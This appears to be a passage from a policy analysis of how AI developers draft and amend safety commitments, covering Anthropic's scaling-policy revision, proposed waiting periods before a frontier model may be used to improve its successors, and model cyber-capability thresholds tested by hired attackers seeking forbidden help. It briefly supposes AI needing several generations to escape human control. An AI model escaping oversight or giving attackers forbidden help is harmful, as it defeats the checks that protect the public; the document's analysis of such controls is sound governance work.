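The critics' case rests on Anthropic's public statements. Version 2.2 describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under that version, if the third level's safeguards were late, Anthropic could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. Otherwise, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) states that the company had "always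 intended" the policy to be a living document. That is consistent with the earlier versions, which all allowed for amendment. But a reader could reasonably have taken the promise to be firm, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

Critics can also point out that Anthropic benefited from a firm promise for more than two years. If the company can drop the promise once keeping it looks burdensome, the promise had little value as a commitment, which is the problem of time inconsistency again.

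The two sides disagree most about whether one company pausing alone would do any good. If rivals would take the lead, the promise was a mistake and Anthropic was right to correct it. If a pause would slow the race or persuade governments to act, Anthropic removed the most valuable part of its policy. Someone who agrees with Karnofsky about pauses can still think that Anthropic misled people in 2023, because whether the promise was wise is a separate question from whether Anthropic presented it honestly.

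Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise on paper that it would not follow, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Anthropic might be the best of the available developers and still not be good enough.

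### Questions to ask of a revision

Five questions help to judge a revision without counting amendments or trusting the company's motives. The answers for version 3.0 follow.

| Question | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Did the old text foresee the occasion? | Only in part: it foresaw careless rivals, but Anthropic said the situation had not arisen |
| Did the revision come before the old text would have constrained the company? | Yes, by months |
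| Who approved it? | The Board, after consulting the Trust |
| What replaced the lost constraint? | Public goals, Risk Reports and promises that depend on competitors |
| Did the company publish its reasons? | Yes, at length, but without a marked-up comparison |

The second answer needs the most care. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two research thresholds. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In November, it determined that it had met the threshold in the revised policy. Under version 2.2, crossing the upper research threshold would have required security against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky thought the company could not build that security in time without pausing.

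The old text may not have forced a pause in November. The old threshold measured growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model, while the new one compares rates of progress. As Zinner notes, the November finding relied on expected future models, but the old definition also covered projected growth, so Anthropic would at least have had to consider whether it applied. Anthropic revised the policy about nine months earlier, which is much better than eight days because critics had time to respond and no single launch depended on the result. But by Karnofsky's account, its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher levels within two years, so they could see roughly what they were giving up.

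The approval was proper but not very independent. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the Board approves them. Only the Trust has some independence from the company, and it has the right to give an opinion but not to veto a change.

Most of what replaced the promise gives outsiders information and doesn't hold back a model. However, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up, according to an announcement by Amodei that Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic dropped the promise so that it would never have to pause. The pause is also less than the old policy promised, because training can continue during it. Since the pause didn't result from a commitment, outsiders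 have no text to cite if Anthropic ends it early.

Anthropic published marked-up comparisons for version 2.2 and versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0. Because 3.0 was a complete rewrite, a line-by-line comparison would have been of little use, but a list of every removed promise, with its replacement or the word "none", would have been useful. Anthropic didn't publish such a list, which left that work to critics.

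On these answers, version 3.0 was an open and well-explained revision, but it removed a constraint before it could apply and replaced it with weaker ones. A reader could therefore reasonably have more trust in Anthropic's candour but less in its next promise to pause.

### Drafting the clause

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new text before any change took effect. Version 3.1 allows publication on the same day. Neither sets a minimum notice period, so a company could follow either clause and still surprise everyone. A stronger clause might include these terms:

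- An amendment that loosens a requirement takes effect 90 days after publication, and one that tightens a requirement takes effect at once. If the direction is unclear, the amendment counts as a loosening.
- A loosening never applies to a model that the company was already testing when it proposed the change.
- A body outside the management, such as Anthropic's Trust, can veto a loosening.
- The company lists every promise it has removed, and publishes any decision about the meaning of a term within 30 days.
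- The company reviews the whole policy on fixed dates, and amends it at other times only to correct an error or respond to an emergency.

Fixed dates make the timing of an amendment less suspicious, because the company set it in advance. For example, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in its October Roadmap to have a new policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027. Critics can prepare for the framework and check whether it weakens the current policy.

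Karnofsky would probably object that a 90-day delay binds a company to its mistakes. That is a real drawback, especially if the old rule lets dangerous models through, so changes that tighten a rule should take effect at once. If the old rule holds back harmless models, the company loses money for three months at most, and in an emergency it can use the escape clause and accept the consequences.

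A company that won't accept a delay can still report its next assessment under both the old wording and the new. If Anthropic had done this in August, readers would have known whether the July amendment changed the answer on AI research. If the two answers agree, the company has removed the suspicion with little extra work, and if they differ, the public learns exactly what the amendment did.

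## Combining the two: one commitment drafted three ways

A drafter can use rules for the fixed steps in a commitment and a standard for deciding whether a model is dangerous. The hard part is joining the two so that judgments made under the standard can't override the rules.

### Four ways to combine them

The simplest combination uses a number to start an assessment and leaves the conclusion to people. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint for autonomy worked this way. So would OpenAI's proposed "common limits", which Kaplan says each company could adopt individually.

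A number used this way can be rough, because a false alarm leads only to an assessment. In the invented cost model, a test cost 1 to apply and an expert judgment cost 12, so a test that sends one model in three to the experts costs 5 per model on average (1 + 12/3). This average leaves out the harm from dangerous models that score too low to reach the experts. The drafter should therefore set the number well below the level that seems dangerous.

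A rebuttable presumption also determines what happens if the assessment is inconclusive. The drafter picks a fact that is easy to check, such as a score, and a conclusion that the company must draw from it unless it can show otherwise. Suppose a model scores above the threshold and the experts can't agree about it. If crossing the threshold only starts an assessment, the company has done its duty and may release the model. If crossing it creates a presumption of danger, the company may not release the model. One of the principles in Amodei's November essay has a similar structure. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security.

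Presumptions can also favour the company. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues explain in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that in the EU, a company that follows the technical standards of an appointed body is presumed to comply with the law. Despite their name, technical standards are usually detailed rules. In AI safety, such a presumption could protect a company that had met an outdated technical standard until somebody proved that its model was dangerous.

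A drafter can also leave a question open but specify who must answer it, when, and with what evidence. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases before training runs do this. OpenAI expects the guidelines to evolve and is working on a framework to codify them, so some of the open questions may become rules.

Finally, part of a text can expire unless someone renews it. The effect of inaction depends on whether a restriction or a power expires. The 1994 US ban on many semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Several surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act also had an expiry date, so the government would have lost them if Congress had done nothing. Congress made most of them permanent in 2006, which shows that an expiry date doesn't guarantee continued review.

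When a restriction on a company expires, the company is freed without having to do anything, so a drafter should usually put expiry dates on permissions, such as a finding that a model is safe. Anthropic instead put a date on a restriction when it delayed its next pretraining run. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved the run from November to January and will extend the delay if its safety and security progress is unsatisfactory. Training will therefore go ahead unless the company decides that it is dissatisfied.

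### Starting with principles and moving to rules

Schuett and colleagues advised governments to start with broad principles (standards, in the sense used here), such as a duty to reduce the risks of frontier AI to an acceptable level. They recommended making the approach more rule-based as best practices emerge and regulators gain expertise.

Their main reason was that the risks were poorly understood and changing fast, and many safety practices were new. They thought a requirement to have a safety framework should stay abstract for the time being, because attempts to set capability thresholds had only just begun and experts disagreed about which safeguards suited which capabilities. Developers employed many of the leading researchers and knew their own models best.

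They wanted specific rules about what developers must report. Governments could already write such rules because the categories of information were fairly clear, and companies had commercial reasons to withhold some of it.

Under the proposal, regulators would also need access to information and the power to correct bad practices, and might station staff permanently in developers' offices. Independent third parties would test models and check whether companies had followed their own policies. Governments would urgently need to build expertise. Schuett and colleagues also assumed that a few large companies could cope with legal uncertainty, and that regulators would be better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. If these assumptions were wrong, more rules might be preferable.

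The assumption about judging is plausible, since finding a hole in a safety argument is often easier than writing the argument. But judging can be hard, as METR found when it assessed research speed at Anthropic. The conflict between developers' interests and the public's also complicates the proposal. The paper concedes that it is unclear which form this conflict favours, because companies may interpret principles to suit themselves but may also game precise rules.

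A company that adopts this approach by itself gets the discretion without the supervision. It also has little reason to move to rules when they become practical, and the proposal sets no date for doing so. An expiry date on each vague term would at least make the company explain, say once a year, why it still can't be more precise.

Regulation can also develop in the opposite direction. American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements had not prevented accidents like Three Mile Island and the industry still found them burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note an important difference, which is that those regulators started out with more expertise than the industry because the US military had developed nuclear technology. Anthropic followed the nuclear pattern when it replaced its fixed tests with a general duty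 to make a case for safety, but without an independent regulator to judge the case.

### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's proposed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones, combines a rule with a standard. As quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the proposal would bar a company from immediately using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The number of days is a rule, but someone would have to judge whether a model is significantly more capable and whether a piece of research improves capabilities.

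Companies have for years used AI in their research for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. Amodei chose a waiting period because he wanted a principled line between that and a model that builds its successor alone. The wait bars the new model from all capabilities research for a time, so no one has to decide how much automation is too much. The agency's power to lengthen the wait suits a company tempted to move too fast, much as a minimum level of savings suits someone tempted to overspend.

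The standard in the trigger is the weak part. Suppose a gain of 5 points on a capability index counts as significant, and a company compares each model with the one before. It could train three models in a row, each 4 points better than the last, and gain 12 points without waiting. A drafter can prevent this by requiring the company to compare each model with the last one that completed a wait.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh adds that safety and security work is exempt and that Amodei calls the company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments. The trigger covers any advance, however small. But it is unclear whether "the frontier" means Anthropic's own best model or the best anywhere, and Anthropic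 can't see its rivals' unreleased models. The 14 days also start only after training, so a company could follow the wording and still use an unfinished model for research. The ban should cover a model from its first use.

Häggström calculated that 14-day waits would add only 84 days, even if AI needs six more generations to escape human control and makes no progress during the waits. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers can keep working with the older model during a wait. Even the longer waits would not satisfy Häggström, who thinks a company on a dangerous path should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

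If the aim is to keep the newest model out of research, the effect of a wait depends on how often the company trains a new model. Suppose it trains a stronger one every 60 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers use the previous model for 14 days out of every 60. With a 60-day wait, they are always one model behind, and with a 90-day wait, they are two models behind half the time.

If the aim is to find out what a model can do before using it, 14 days may be too short. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to concluding that it was. The wait could instead end after 14 days or when the company publishes its assessment, whichever comes later. The company would then have to publish before using the model, so it would gain nothing by staying silent.

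### The three drafts

The drafts below all concern the risk that a model helps people carry out cyber-attacks. The benchmark and the figures are invented. As a pure rule, the commitment might read:

> Before releasing a model, the company will run the 2026 edition of Benchmark C. Each of its 100 tasks asks for a working attack on a known software flaw. The model gets ten attempts at each task, with the tools listed in Annex 1, and solves the task if any attempt works. If the model solves 50 or more tasks, the company will not release it until hired attackers have made 1,000 attempts to get the forbidden help listed in Annex 2 and have succeeded fewer than ten times.

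As a pure standard:

> The company will not release a model that could significantly increase the risk of serious cyber-attacks unless its safeguards reduce that risk to an acceptable level. It will assess its models by suitable methods and at suitable times.

As a combination:

> 1. Presumption. The company will treat a model as dangerous if it solves 50 or more tasks on the current edition of Benchmark C under the conditions in Annex 1, or if the reviewer publishes reasons for thinking it dangerous.
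> 2. Testing. The company will test a model before release, before giving it a new kind of tool, and every 90 days while customers use it. Each test will use the strongest tools then available to the company or the public.
> 3. Consequence. Only vetted defenders may use a dangerous model until hired attackers have made 1,000 attempts to get the help listed in Annex 2 and have succeeded fewer than ten times.
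> 4. Rebuttal. The company may treat the model as harmless if it publishes its reasons and the reviewer agrees in writing. The evidence must include 200 hours of work by the model, with its refusals removed, against each of ten well-protected systems that the reviewer chooses.
> 5. Reviewer. Each January, the company will draw a reviewer by lot from a published list of at least four organisations with no financial interest in the company. If the reviewer rejects a rebuttal, clause 3 still applies and the reviewer publishes its reasons.
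> 6. Rivals. Another company's conduct does not rebut the presumption. In an emergency, the company may suspend clause 3 for up to 30 days, once a year, after publishing its reasons.
> 7. Expiry. The pass mark, the edition of the benchmark and the annexes expire every six months, or immediately if the reviewer accepts three rebuttals in a row. Until the company publishes replacements that the reviewer has approved, it will treat every new model as dangerous.

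The combined version is much longer, mostly because of the procedure it adds, and somebody has to pay for the reviewer and the tests. The company still has to judge whether the model could help attackers, but clause 4 sets how much work it must do before it may conclude that the model could not.

### Four events

The table compares how the three drafts would apply if the benchmark became too easy, new tools made an existing model more capable without retraining, a rival released a similar model without safeguards, or an outside evaluator disagreed with the company.

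| Event | Draft | Must the company amend the text? | Who would notice a departure? | What could a self-interested company get away with? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark saturates | Rule | Yes, or every new model meets the trigger | Anyone, since the text is public | Picking a new test and pass mark that suit its next model |
| | Standard | No | Staff who know the old tests | Switching to a test on which its model does badly |
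| | Combination | At the next renewal | The reviewer | Proposing a lenient replacement |
| New tools | Rule | Yes, to require another test | Nobody, because there is no breach | Adding powerful tools the day after the test |
| | Standard | No | Staff, or the public after an attack | Deciding that it isn't yet time to reassess |
| | Combination | No | The reviewer, from the test dates | Up to 90 days' delay over tools that others build |
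| Careless rival | Rule | Yes, if it wants to match the rival | Anyone | Loosening the rule and blaming competition |
| | Standard | No | Almost nobody | Arguing that its model adds no risk |
| | Combination | Only if it wants to match the rival for more than 30 days | Anyone | One suspension a year for a doubtful emergency |
| Evaluator disagrees | Rule | No | Anyone who can rerun the test | Ignoring every objection except a different score |
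| | Standard | No | Readers, if the evaluator may publish | Releasing the model anyway |
| | Combination | No | Anyone, since the reviewer publishes | Resubmitting rebuttals until the reviewer gives way |

The first event happened to OpenAI when Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench. OpenAI's framework uses scores only as evidence, so the company could switch to a newer test at once. Under the rule, it would have needed an amendment, and could have chosen the new pass mark after seeing how the model did. For example, if a model solved 12 of 20 new tasks, the company could set the mark at 15 and let it through. Under the combined version, the reviewer has to approve the new mark, and the old one catches every model until then. A rebuttal takes a manageable amount of time, because 200 hours is just over eight days if the model works on all ten systems at once.

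A company may still have to amend a commitment drafted as a standard. OpenAI's definition of Critical is broad enough to cover Astra, yet Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its framework after the model neared that level. The framework had included little detail about which safeguards such a model would need.

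The rule works worst when new tools make a model more capable. Suppose a model solves 35 tasks at release, and 60 six months later with software that divides the work among many copies of it. Under the rule, the company never has to test the model again, so it keeps its promise throughout. OpenAI described the Critical threshold in terms of what a model can do "with the right tools and access", and its published scores for Astra reflect the access it gives approved defenders, not the default settings. The standard also covers what a model "could" do, but that helps only if someone in the company decides to check.

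The best honest case for departing from the text arises when a rival drops its filters. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a company that holds its model back may mostly be hurting its own customers. The standard lets the company act on this argument privately. If the rival then restores its filters after a month of criticism, the company no longer has that reason for dropping its own, but nobody knows to ask for them back because it never stated the reason in public. Under the combined version, a suspension expires automatically after 30 days.

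Clause 3 also weakens the case for a suspension, because vetted defenders can use the model throughout. OpenAI similarly gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities before extending it to a wider group of defenders. But if the rival's model stays available for years, the company must keep following a burdensome clause unless it openly amends the text.

Some disagreements between the company and an evaluator are just random variation in test scores. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its score will fall between about 40 and 60 in 95 per cent of runs, so two honest testers might easily get 47 and 52. The rule should specify which run counts. Larger disputes are about whether the test measures the danger at all, and the rule gives the evaluator no role in those.

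In the combined version, either the company or the evaluator can restrict a model, but both must agree before the company treats a high-scoring model as harmless. Suppose each misjudges one model in ten, independently. Both will miss only 1 per cent of dangerous models, but at least one will wrongly object to 19 per cent of harmless ones. That trade is reasonable when a missed danger does far more harm than a delay. However, the errors probably aren't independent, since the evaluator relies largely on the company's data, so both would miss more than 1 per cent of dangerous models.

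### Where the combination still fails

The number may measure the wrong thing. Benchmark C tests whether a model can write attacks on software flaws, but a model could break into companies with stolen passwords without writing any. Such a model might score 20 and escape the presumption. The reviewer can still object under clause 1, but reviewers with limited time will look first at the models above the threshold. Renewal every six months doesn't help if each new edition tests the same skill.

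A number can also be suitable for one purpose and too high for another. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a leaked draft bill that would have blocked models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses the same figures to define the catastrophic risks that developers must describe. Describing a possible harm is easy, but a government that wants to block a model has to show beforehand that the harm is likely enough. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised changes.

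The reviewer may come to depend on the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and its protocols cover dispute resolution, conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Such measures can limit how much a job offer influences an individual assessor, but they do less to reduce an organisation's dependence on continued access. METR also works inside Anthropic, so the pool of reviewers is small.

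Drawing lots helps only if some organisations on the list are strict. Suppose two of the four would accept a weak rebuttal. If the company picks its own reviewer, it can be sure of approval, but a lottery cuts the chance to one half. Allowing an appeal to a second reviewer, drawn from the other three, would raise the chance to five in six, because the company would appeal only when it lost. This is why clause 5 has no appeal. If two reviewers both had to accept the rebuttal from the start, the chance would fall to one in six. However, the company still writes the list, and all four organisations may want to be invited back.

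Rebuttals may also become routine. If the benchmark gets easier and the company rebuts the presumption for every model, staff will start copying the last set of reasons and the reviewer will start skimming them. Clause 7 limits this by making the numbers expire after three accepted rebuttals in a row. Suppose a good number catches harmless models 30 per cent of the time and an outdated one 90 per cent of the time. Three correct rebuttals in a row would then happen about 3 per cent of the time with the good number and 73 per cent with the outdated one. A lax reviewer can also produce three approvals in a row, so someone else should read the three sets of reasons before the company writes a new number.
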